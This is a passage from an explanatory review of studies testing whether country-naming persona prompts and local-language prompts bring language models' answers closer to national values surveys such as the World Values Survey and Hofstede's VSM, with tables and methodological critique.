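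*Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested eight models on eight countries. Naming the country often brought a model closer to that country, but the effect was also uneven, varying a great deal by country and model. Using a personal name instead of the country, a weaker cue, influenced the answers less reliably.

He also found that a shorter distance didn't always go with movement in the right direction. For example, suppose a country is 3 units further towards survival values than the model's default and equally secular. A persona prompt moves the model 1 unit towards survival values, but also 1 unit towards secular values, which is the wrong direction. The distance falls from 3 to √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, even though the model is now less like the country on religion and the family.

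In 2026, Abels and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B, the most recent model on the map. When asked to answer as the average person from a particular country, it moved towards that country, but its answers "consistently fall short of the target country's position". They chose nine places on the outer edge of the map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan) and added the United Kingdom. A shortfall is easier to find at the edge, because any pull towards the middle leaves the model short of its target. The places tested include Jordan, so GPT-4o's near-perfect result there may not carry over to other models.

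Abels and colleagues also tested twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on 35 World Values Survey questions other than the ten map questions. They measured the average error in predicting each country's mean answer. Prompts that named the country gave fairly good predictions for the United Kingdom and significantly worse ones for countries that are underrepresented in training data, such as Ghana. Larger models were not clearly better, which agrees with the result for the two GPT-OSS models.

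### "Simple, flexible, and accessible"

Tao and colleagues describe persona prompting as "a simple, flexible, and accessible approach", and it is, compared with the alternatives. Users only have to add one sentence to the prompt, in whatever language they use. Training a model on local data can improve its cultural alignment, but few organisations can afford it. Tao and colleagues' examples of such models are a Swedish version of GPT from AI Sweden and a Japanese model backed by Japan's government. Changing the prompt language doesn't help people who have to write in English at work but want to express their own country's values. For instance, someone who drafts emails with GPT might come across as more trusting of others than they meant to.

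They also claim more broadly that simple prompts are enough for a model to reproduce meaningful cultural differences, and they connect this with the psychologist Nicholas Buttrick's description of language models as "compression algorithms" for human culture. The results for Jordan are good evidence for the claim, but those for Finland and Taiwan suggest that models sometimes badly distort the cultures they reproduce.

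The paper calls persona prompting "not a panacea", because with the three GPT-4 models it failed to help or made things worse for 19–29% of countries. The ten prompt wordings showed no systematic differences, but they were close synonyms and all in English. People's answers to values surveys correlate with some of their behaviour, but the same cannot be assumed of a model, so the results may not carry over to longer texts or everyday conversations. The findings are also hard to explain because OpenAI's models are closed, and hard to reproduce because the company withdraws old versions. Eren and colleagues avoid the problems of closed models but share most of the other limitations. Their tests were also in English with short, fixed answers, and they warn that a shorter distance on a two-dimensional map does not guarantee appropriate behaviour in open-ended use.

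The same persona prompt, with only the country's name changed, can make the answers much better for a Jordanian and much worse for a Finn. Users can't tell from the reply whether the prompt helped. They would need survey data for their country and a way to score the model against it. Tao and colleagues advise users, especially those outside English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, to evaluate the output critically, but the largest loss in their results was for Finland, which is in Protestant Europe. They also recommend that developers and toolmakers test persona prompts country by country. This is more practical, because a company can run 10,700 prompts more easily than a user who is writing an email.

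## Does asking in the local language bring a model closer to its speakers?

Changing the prompt language nearly always changes a model's answers, but often brings them no closer to those of the language's speakers. In a recent example, Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language of their prompts to GPT-5.4, and its answers shifted noticeably without getting closer on average. People also apply this fix without thinking of it as one when they write to a chatbot in Danish, for example, and they may expect the reply to suit Denmark.

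Most of the evidence comes from older models and looks contradictory. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompts. Several studies that report a benefit also named a nationality in the prompt, so they tested the local language together with a persona.

### Thirteen languages and three early models

The fill-in-the-blank test by Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, named no country. The three models were mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, and a typical sentence was "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". In each language, the researchers compared the probabilities of two opposite words:

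score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

If a model gives "important" a probability of 6% and "unimportant" 2%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Each language stood for one country, for instance Farsi for Iran and Tagalog for the Philippines. The researchers then checked whether countries that scored high in the model also scored high in the surveys.

On the WVS questions, the models' answers differed significantly for 42% to 51% of country pairs, depending on the model, but the differences did not match those in the surveys. Arora and colleagues calculated 51 correlations with the survey results, 18 for Hofstede's dimensions and 33 for WVS topics. They ranged from −0.44 to 0.50, and none was significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

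The models' results also differed from each other. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages, yet their scores for religious values correlated at only 0.09. If training on text in a language reliably gave a model the values of that language's speakers, the correlation should have been much higher.

Correlations are higher for some countries, but not consistently. XLM-R's scores in Urdu correlated with Pakistan's at 0.99 on Hofstede's dimensions but only 0.23 on the WVS topics. In Turkish, its correlations with Turkey's scores were −0.71 and −0.86.

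### Studies that also name a nationality

The first results in favour of local languages came from ChatGPT. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, asked it Hofstede's 24 questions in English and in four other languages. Every prompt mentioned a nationality or culture, usually with a phrase such as "For an average Chinese". These are the correlations between ChatGPT's scores on the six dimensions and the country's published scores:

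| Country | English, "For an average…" | English, "In the … culture setting" | Country's own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

Prompting in the country's own language gave the best result in all four rows. But each correlation compares just six pairs of numbers, and none of those in the table is statistically significant. Switching to Chinese raised the correlation for China by 1.31, while rewording the English prompt raised it by 1.09, so most of the gain did not require changing the language.

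Another problem is that correlations across the six dimensions depend on Hofstede's unpublished constants, one for each dimension. Cao and colleagues set them all to zero. If they had used 110 for long-term orientation, the correlations for China would have been 0.09 in English and 0.60 in Chinese, and the gain would have been 0.51 instead of 1.31.

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared several models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, using prompts in Arabic and English. According to the summary in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, a model built for Arabic, were closer to people in a country when prompted in that country's main language. Overall, the models were still closer to Americans than to Egyptians.

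A third model, mT0-XXL, was an exception because it matched Americans worse in English than in Arabic. Its training text was more evenly divided among languages, and the summary suggests that a model covering many languages may handle each one less well. The prompts also described individual respondents, including their social class, so here too language was combined with a persona.

The largest shifts come from *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024), which didn't measure closeness to speakers. The study gave six models the VSM in English and Chinese, and each model answered as 54 imaginary people of different nationalities, ages and sexes. For each nationality, the researchers calculated how much further its scores lay from those in the other language than from those in the same language. They divided the result by the distance between real countries, so a value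 above 1 means a larger gap than the one between nations. As a comparison, they kept the prompt in English and changed the order of the answer options.

| Model | English to Chinese | Options reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that language influences a model's values more than anything else they tested. For Qwen 14B and Mixtral, however, reordering the answer options made at least as much difference, and that isn't a cultural effect. The study also doesn't establish whether the answers in Chinese were closer to those of Chinese people, because its score measures how far the answers moved but not in which direction.

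### Advice in 36 languages

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, tested language and nationality separately. They wrote 50 forced-choice requests for advice on each of five Hofstede dimensions. In one request, a medicine makes the user very ill but protects relatives with weak immune systems. Advising the user to take it counts as collectivist, and advising against it counts as individualist. The researchers used a translation model to put the requests into 35 other languages. They chose languages they could tie to one country, such as Ukrainian, and left out Spanish and Arabic because each is a majority language in more than a dozen countries.

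They then correlated each country's Hofstede score with the share of advice on the matching side. These are the results when only the language changed:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.48 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Achievement (formerly masculinity) | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.35 | −0.13 | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
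| Long-term orientation | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Power distance | 0.02 | −0.24 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.03 |

Only the two OpenAI models have a clearly positive correlation, and only on individualism. Ten of the 25 correlations are below −0.1. Llama 3, for example, tended to be less likely to recommend accepting authority when asked in the languages of countries where people accept it more.

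The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which correlations are significant. The text lists only one, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.71 on individualism in widely used languages. The table marks most of them as significant at the 0.001 level, including GPT-4's −0.04. A correlation that small would reach that level only with several thousand data points, so the calculation must have treated individual replies as independent. If each of the 36 countries is one data point, only correlations beyond about ±0.33 are significant at the 0.05 level. Five correlations are, and three of them are negative.

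The result also depends on which country scores a study uses. Kharchenko and colleagues used a revised set in which the United States scores 60 on individualism, rather than 91 as in the older tables, and Japan has a similar score. The models gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States, which fits the older scores better than the revised ones.

### Does greater skill in a language help?

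Poor language skills could explain some of these failures. One of Llama 3's replies in Italian included the stage direction "(drumroll)" in English. If skill is the problem, local-language prompts should work better as models improve. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

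The researchers had the models invent interviews rather than fill in a questionnaire. The prompt described a researcher who interviews ten "representative citizens" about a topic, such as divorce or the death penalty, and asked for a short summary of each interview. It named no country, so its language was the only clue to where the citizens came from. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each summary as for, against or neither. If eight imaginary Danes approve of divorce and two disapprove, the score for that topic is 0.8. The researchers calculated the share of real respondents in favour from the WVS and the European Values Study, and measured cultural alignment as the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

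The researchers combined 35 topics, each phrased five ways, with ten versions of the instruction, making 1,750 possible prompts. For each model and language, they drew 300 of these prompts and got between 111 and 299 usable replies.

To measure skill, they averaged each model's results on three or four standard tests in the language, including one on Danish idioms and the Brazilian bar exam. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates several influences at once and gives every model its own starting level:

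alignment = starting level of the model + 0.62 × consistency + b × skill

The coefficient b could differ by language and by developer. Consistency is the correlation between a model's scores across repeated answers on the same topics.

For Gemma, b was positive and significant in all four languages, so more skilled Gemma models gave answers closer to those of the speakers. The OpenAI models showed no such pattern. The last column of the table comes from a second regression, which tested whether a model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of people in the countries where the language is native.

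| Language | Effect of skill, OpenAI models | p-value | Models with a bias towards the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0 of 6 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 | 5 of 6 |

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help only up to a point. A model that barely understands Danish can't answer like a Dane, but once it is fluent, other things matter more. The test results fit this idea. In Danish, the Gemma models' averages run from about 30% to 66%, and the OpenAI models' from 67% to 74%. But greater skill might still help the OpenAI models, since three models that differ by only seven points can't provide a reliable estimate of its effect.

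Consistency had a much clearer effect. In the regression, a model with 0.2 higher consistency has about 0.12 higher alignment, a big difference when the best alignment in the study was around 0.4. Resampled human survey data had a consistency between 0.66 and 0.84. The models fell below this range in every language, especially outside English.

Random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with every country's, which can distort comparisons between languages. If the answers vary more in Danish than in English, the Danish answers will seem to match Danes less well than the English answers match Americans, even if the model's typical answers suit both populations equally well. The test for a bias towards the United States is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the same set of answers with two populations.

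Even the best alignment is low. The best models resembled the speakers of a language less than most countries in the study resemble each other. Most pairs of countries correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, although these correlations use a slightly different formula.

### One language, many countries

One explanation for such weak results is that people in different countries can share a language but answer differently. Wedgwood and colleagues compare answers to Arabic prompts with those of respondents in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, answers to English prompts with those in Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and answers to Spanish prompts with those in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. If the average answers to a question in three Spanish-speaking countries were 3, 5 and 7, a model that always gave the same answer in Spanish would be wrong by at least 1.33 points on average, however good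 its Spanish was.

English is the extreme case of a language shared by many countries. When Rystrøm and colleagues compared the models' English answers with several English-speaking countries, the OpenAI models were closest to the United States and the Gemma models to Canada. For Nigeria, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* can't test the effect of language, because English is both the country's official language and the study's default. Some researchers avoid the problem of shared languages by treating a whole region as one culture, as *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* does with the Arab countries, but this hides the differences between those countries.

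If the mismatch were the main reason for the poor results, models should do well in languages spoken mostly in one country. Arora and colleagues and Kharchenko and colleagues chose such languages for this reason, and still found little or no match with the surveys. Five of six models leaned towards the United States in Dutch, but none did in Portuguese, even though Brazil and Portugal share the language and have distinct values. The mismatch limits what prompt language can achieve, but there must be another problem.

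### Values learned through English

Kharchenko and colleagues favour another explanation, that models learn about other cultures mainly from English text, much of it written by outsiders. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT's replies in other languages often resemble those of a system that translates the question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back.

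A system like that would give nearly the same answers in every language. This fits *LLMs and Cultural Values*, where answers varied far less across languages than across human populations. It fits Zhong and colleagues' results less well, since all six of their models shifted by more than half the distance between real countries. But those models were weaker, and some of the shift may have come from misunderstanding. Two of the Llama 2 models replied so badly in Chinese that the researchers had to let them answer the Chinese questions in English.

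Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch partly to test where a model's values come from. If the model learns them from text in each language, its Danish answers should resemble those of Danes. If they come from later training, which is mostly in English, its answers should lean towards the United States. The Dutch results fit the second account, the Portuguese results do not, and the Danish results are in between. The lean was also weaker in the larger Gemma models in Dutch and in the later OpenAI models in Danish, so English-heavy training doesn't seem to set a model's values permanently.

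There is better evidence for a weaker version of the claim, that models can use their knowledge of a country when prompted in English. The persona prompt that brought GPT-4o so close to Jordan was in English, not Arabic. However, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* found that further training Llama 2 in different languages changed its answers to cultural questions, so text in other languages has some influence.

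Tests with Chinese models could help answer this question, but they often change the language and the developer together. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), American models with English prompts and Chinese models with Chinese prompts each followed the pattern of their own country's Hofstede scores. The American models treated unpaid internships as unfair, while the Chinese models accepted them as a privilege that people in power can grant. The difference could come from the language, the developer or both. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) and *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) are better suited to the question because they vary the prompt language with and without a stated nationality.

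Even text by native speakers may give a model the wrong idea of a country. Arora and colleagues note that a small, unrepresentative group of editors writes each edition of Wikipedia, and that people with good internet access write more of the text on the web. People may also express themselves differently online than to an interviewer. A model that learned about Romania only from Romanian websites could still match the average Romanian respondent poorly.

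### Differences between translations

The meaning of the questions may change from one language to another. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the WVS translates its questionnaire into every language spoken natively by at least 15% of a country's population, which came to more than 50 translations in the latest wave. Questions from earlier waves keep their earlier translation, which makes it easier to compare a country with its own past but doesn't guarantee that a question means the same thing in two languages. Even in careful translations, an item such as "having casual sex" could mean something different in German and in Arabic.

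A model that condemned casual sex in Arabic and accepted it in German might be reacting partly to a question that changed in translation. If it received the official translation in each language, its answers could still be compared fairly with those of local respondents, who answered the same wording, but its German and Arabic answers couldn't be compared fairly with each other.

Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT, in English and in Japanese, how important personal time is to an average Japanese person. It chose "of utmost importance" in English and the middle option in Japanese. The researchers present this as a cultural difference that the English prompt had hidden. But the middle option in their Japanese prompt means something closer to "important" than to "of moderate importance", so the two answers differ less than their scores of 1 and 3 suggest.

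Machine translation creates the opposite problem, because the model answers a wording that no respondent saw. Arora and colleagues, Kharchenko and colleagues and Rystrøm and colleagues all used it. Rystrøm and colleagues checked the prompts by hand. Arora and colleagues had native speakers of six of the 13 languages rate 26 sentences. The average score for preserving the meaning was 4.73 out of 5, and the lowest was 4.04, for Bengali. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain why none of the 51 correlations was significant, although nobody rated the other seven languages.

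None of these studies measures how much of the shift in answers between languages comes from the translation. A simple check would be to give a model two equally good translations of the same prompt into one language. If its answers differed as much as they do between languages, the shift would be weak evidence of a cultural effect.

### Less widely used languages

Local-language prompts may not work better in languages with more text online. Kharchenko and colleagues divided 36 languages into three groups by their share of internet content (more than 1%, 0.1% to 1%, and less than 0.1%). For GPT-4's advice on uncertainty avoidance, the correlations were −0.66, 0.31 and −0.53 respectively, so the middle group did best and the languages most common online did worst. The researchers infer that more training text alone won't solve the problem. That may be true, but each correlation depends on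 only about a dozen countries, and the pattern wasn't always the same for GPT-4o.

The older models show no advantage for big languages either. Of the languages Arora and colleagues tested, Tagalog had the smallest Wikipedia (about 43,000 articles) and German the largest (nearly 2.7 million). On the WVS topics, mBERT's scores correlated at 0.67 with those of the Philippines and at 0.13 with those of Germany.

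There is little evidence on small languages. Arora and colleagues included only languages with at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which excludes many small ones. The 2026 study by Wedgwood and colleagues covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, which all have hundreds of millions of speakers. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Yoruba, Malayalam, and English* (2024) covers two smaller languages, but the models it tested are now out of date. The recent studies tested Kenya and Nigeria only in English, so their results don't apply to someone who writes to a chatbot in Swahili or Yoruba.

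## Which fix does more, and do they add up?

When researchers try both fixes on the same models, an English persona prompt that names a country usually brings the answers closer to that country's survey results than prompting in its language does. Using both at once adds little, and by some measures works less well than the English persona alone.

Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made the first three-way comparison. They drew their question set, GlobalOpinionQA, from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They asked one model each question in English with no country named, in English with a country named, and in Russian, Chinese or Turkish with no country named. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United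 States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries.

Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country brought the model's answers closer to those of that country's respondents on some questions but not on others. On one question, naming China changed the model's answer without making it more like Chinese respondents' answers. Translating the question did not consistently help either. They never used both fixes in the same prompt, so their results don't show whether the gains add up.

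### How far the answers move, and in which direction

The largest comparison is *LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They asked ten models 63 questions, 39 from the WVS and all 24 from the VSM. They used four kinds of prompt in 11 languages, each language paired with one country, and ran every prompt 12 times, for a total of 332,640 answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are already dated.

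Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used four prompts for Turkey. A Turkish prompt that asked for the perspective of "a human" tested language alone, an English prompt that asked for the perspective of a Turkish person tested the persona alone, and a Turkish prompt that asked for the perspective of a Turkish person tested both fixes together. The fourth prompt was in Turkish and stated no perspective, and they left all prompts of that kind out of the analysis.

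| | Language alone | Both together | English persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across countries, WVS | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Spread across countries, VSM | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with surveys, WVS | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with surveys, VSM | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The spread is the coefficient of variation of a model's answers across the 11 countries, averaged over questions and models. Human answers to the WVS questions have a spread of 0.21. The correlations are across countries, averaged over 23 WVS questions or the six VSM dimensions.

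On the WVS, changing the prompt language moved the answers about as much as naming the country did, and on the VSM it moved them more. But the shifts from changing the language matched the real differences between countries much less closely. On power distance, for instance, the average correlation was −0.04 with language alone, 0.26 with both fixes and 0.62 with a persona prompt in English.

Prompt language alone did work on some questions. The correlation was 0.62 for whether casual sex is justifiable and 0.55 for the importance of religion, and countries differ widely on both.

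Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report no significance tests. With 11 countries, a single correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the result for any one model and question means little. The ranking of the prompts is more convincing. In all ten models, and on both surveys, the English persona had the highest average correlation and language alone the lowest. The gap was sometimes large, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which went from 0.04 with language alone to 0.43 with an English persona on the WVS questions. But the ten models answer much alike, so they aren't ten independent confirmations.

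The VSM figures also have a small problem, because the preprint's formulas for individualism and achievement use a weight of 25 where the manual has 35. The error may have slightly changed the correlations for these two dimensions, but it applies to all three kinds of prompt and doesn't affect the WVS results.

### Matching one country at a time

The ranking is less clear in the correlations that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté calculated for each country across the 23 WVS questions. The default column comes from the English prompt that asks for the perspective of "a human".

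| Country | Default | Language alone | Both together | English persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
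| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The English persona raised the correlation for all 11 countries. Changing the language raised it for eight of the ten countries where that is possible and lowered it for Germany and Russia. For people who already write to a chatbot in their own language, the most useful comparison is between the "language alone" and "both together" columns, which shows that adding the nationality helped in every row.

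Whether the persona should be in English or the local language depends on the country. Of the ten countries other than the United States, five did better with the persona in their own language and five with it in English. The local language was clearly better for Turkey, and English was clearly better for Russia. Chance variation between runs is probably small, because the two prompts for the United States are identical and their scores differ by only 0.01.

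The correlations between each persona and the other countries are more troubling. In English, the prompts for Egypt asked for the perspective of an Arab person, and the answers matched people in six other countries better than those countries' own personas did:

| Country | Persona from that country, in English | Arab persona, in English |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Turkey | 0.32 | 0.62 |
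| Iran | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Russia | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Part of the gain from naming a country may come from making the answers less Western rather than from good knowledge of that country. If the models were drawing on such knowledge, a Turkish persona should match Turks better than an Arab persona does. The Indian persona hardly made the answers less Western, since they correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and at 0.20 with Indians'. Neither fix, nor the two together, overcame the models' general closeness to Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

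### Why a persona in the local language does no better

Combining the two fixes raises the average correlation for a single country from 0.39 to 0.57, barely above the 0.55 for the English persona alone. If the separate gains of 0.08 for the language and 0.16 for the persona added up, it would reach about 0.63. Adding the language to the persona lowered the correlations across countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had not expected this, and it contradicts the much smaller study by Cao and colleagues, who found local-language personas better.

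Rigouts Terryn and Bulté offer two explanations. Changing the language may shift answers in ways unrelated to culture, which can hide the useful differences that the persona produces. Models may also hold their knowledge of other cultures mainly in English, an explanation close to the one Kharchenko and colleagues favour.

A rough calculation can help to separate the two. Suppose a persona has the same effect in every language, and that the language adds a separate effect of its own. The correlation for both fixes together should then be

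r = (r_P × s_P + r_L × s_L) / √(s_P² + s_L²)

where r_P and s_P are the correlation and spread for the English persona, and r_L and s_L are those for language alone. For the WVS this gives

(0.44 × 0.18 + 0.23 × 0.16) / √(0.18² + 0.16²) = 0.48

Adding the language should thus have improved slightly on the English persona's 0.44, but the actual figure is 0.38. For the VSM, the formula predicts 0.39 and the actual figure is 0.28. Interference from the language would explain part of the drop on the VSM but none of it on the WVS. The persona seems to bring out less knowledge when the instruction is in another language, which fits the second explanation better. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it uses averages over many questions and models, and the spread and the correlations don't cover exactly the same items.

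Poor translation is unlikely to be the cause. The WVS questions used the survey's official translations, and native speakers corrected the researchers' machine translations.

On some questions, combining the two fixes did work best. Japanese respondents rate casual sex as hardly ever justifiable, at 2.67 out of 10. The models came closer to that rating when prompted in Japanese to answer as a Japanese person than when prompted in Japanese without the persona or in English with it.

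### Twenty personas in twenty languages

In these tests the persona was always written in English or the country's own language. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, by Nicholas Sukiennik and colleagues at Tsinghua University, also includes mismatched pairs, such as an Egyptian persona in Thai. They gave the VSM to five American and five Chinese models, all since superseded. Each model played an average person from each of 20 countries in each of 20 languages, for 400 combinations. The study can show whether a persona works better in the matching language, but it can't measure the effect of language alone because every prompt named a country.

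Sukiennik and colleagues report that prompting in a country's language usually improved a model's match with that country. American models matched the United States better in English and China better in Chinese. But Chinese models showed the opposite pattern, and in both languages they matched the United States better than the American models did.

A bigger problem was that the personas barely differed. Whatever the country, the scores ended up near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. A country like India, whose published scores are close to the average of the 20 countries, then looks well matched by accident. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues devised a deviation ratio:

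deviation ratio = average gap between the country and the 20-country average / average gap between the model and the country

The paper's text describes the top line of the ratio as the model's distance from the average, but its formula uses the country's published scores. The ratio therefore compares the error from assigning every country the average score with the models' error. Suppose a country lies 15 points from the average on a typical dimension, and the models are off by 20 points when they play someone from there. The ratio is 15 / 20 = 0.75, and using the average would have been more accurate.

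The personas did badly by this measure. Only the United States (1.99), Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), India (1.02) and Spain (1.02) had a ratio above 1. The other 15 countries were below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. Hofstede's constant is unknown, so the exact values depend on how the researchers rescaled the models' scores. A ratio of 0.96 or 1.02 is therefore best read as a tie, but the American lead is too large to dismiss that easily.

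The ratio was also higher for countries whose main language has more content on the web. The United States is far above the other countries on both measures, so it may account for much of this correlation.

### American and Chinese personas in two languages

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (December 2025), by James Luther and Donald Brown of the University of Virginia, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It prompted each model in English and in Chinese, with no country named, with an American persona and with a Chinese one. Each of these six prompts produced 20 simulated respondents per model, with randomness set to its maximum so that their answers would vary.

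To measure closeness, they added up the absolute distances between a model's six VSM scores and the country's published ones. Dividing their totals by six models and six dimensions gives the average distance in points:

| Prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| English, persona from that country | 19.0 | 26.3 |
| Chinese, no country named | 24.1 | 31.8 |
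| Chinese, persona from that country | 23.8 | 29.4 |

For China, the prompts rank in the same order as in the correlations across countries, with a persona prompted in English first, both fixes together second, and language alone third. A Chinese persona cut the distance by 11.2 points in English but only 2.4 in Chinese, which also suggests that personas work less well outside English.

Naming the country usually helps more than changing the prompt language, but the United States is an exception. Someone who writes in Chinese and wants American answers would have gained 5.9 points by switching to English, but only 0.3 by asking the model in Chinese to answer as an American.

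Individual models also varied widely. GPT-4.1 came closest to China when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country, and adding a Chinese persona moved it further away. GPT-5 moved towards China with a Chinese persona but still differed from it by more than 20 points per dimension on average. Both DeepSeek models, though developed by a Chinese company, stayed closer to the United States than to China with all six prompts.

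Luther and Brown conclude that the models have a general bias towards the United States. But their distances depend on Hofstede's unpublished constants, so they had to choose their own, and for each dimension they picked one that centres the models' scores on 50. This favours whichever country has published scores closer to 50.

The scores that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté list for the two countries show how much this matters:

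| Dimension | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 80 |
| Individualism | 91 | 20 |
| Achievement | 62 | 66 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 30 |
| Long-term orientation | 26 | 87 |
| Indulgence | 68 | 24 |
| Average distance from 50 | 18.2 | 26.5 |

A model that scored exactly 50 on everything, and so had no cultural leaning on this scale, would look American because it would be 18.2 points from the United States and 26.5 from China. It would also do about as well as the best prompts in the study, which averaged 18.2 points for the United States and 26.3 for China. The models may favour the United States, and other evidence supports this, but these distances can't establish it.

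The constant also affects how much each fix appears to help. Suppose a persona prompt raises a model's score from 40 to 60 and the country's published score is 80. The distance falls from 40 to 20. If the constant is 30 points higher, the same answers give scores of 70 and 90, and the distance is 10 both before and after. If it is 50 points higher, the scores are 90 and 110, and the prompt appears to make the match worse.

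Because the constants come from the models' own scores, they can change whenever a study adds a model or a country. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the same survey to eight models, with personas from six countries and prompts only in English. With no country named, DeepSeek-V3's total distance from the United States was 97.1 points, compared with 68.5 in the other study. DeepSeek-V3.1's was 52.13, compared with 76.25, which reversed the order of the two models. They also used 50 simulated respondents instead of 20, which may explain some of the change.

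They could have avoided the problem by comparing only the difference between the two personas with the published difference, as Asseri and Asseri did for Saudis and Americans. The constant doesn't affect Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's VSM correlations either, so their ranking of the prompts is the stronger evidence, although it comes from older models.

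## Which countries, topics and wordings gain, and which lose?

Most recent models match a country's survey results better when asked how someone from there would answer than when told to answer as that person. The gains go mainly to countries whose results differ sharply from the model's default answers, and are largest on questions about religion. Britain, Canada and the United States gain little, and lose with some models. The fullest evidence comes from Wedgwood and colleagues, who in July 2026 compared four wordings of the same 101 questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

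### Four wordings of the same question

The plainest prompt contains only the question and its answer options, in the country's language. The others add a sentence. For Kenya, this is "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" or, in the forecasting prompt, "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" For Jordan, the whole prompt is in Arabic, including the added sentence. The persona prompts for non-English-speaking countries therefore combine a persona with the local language, and the study has no English persona prompts for those countries to compare them with.

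Dividing directional alignment by the starting gap gives the share of the gap that a prompt closes. A negative share means the gap grew. GPT-5.4's default answers had an average gap of 0.344, and the persona prompt reduced it by 0.031, or 9%.

| | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
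| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

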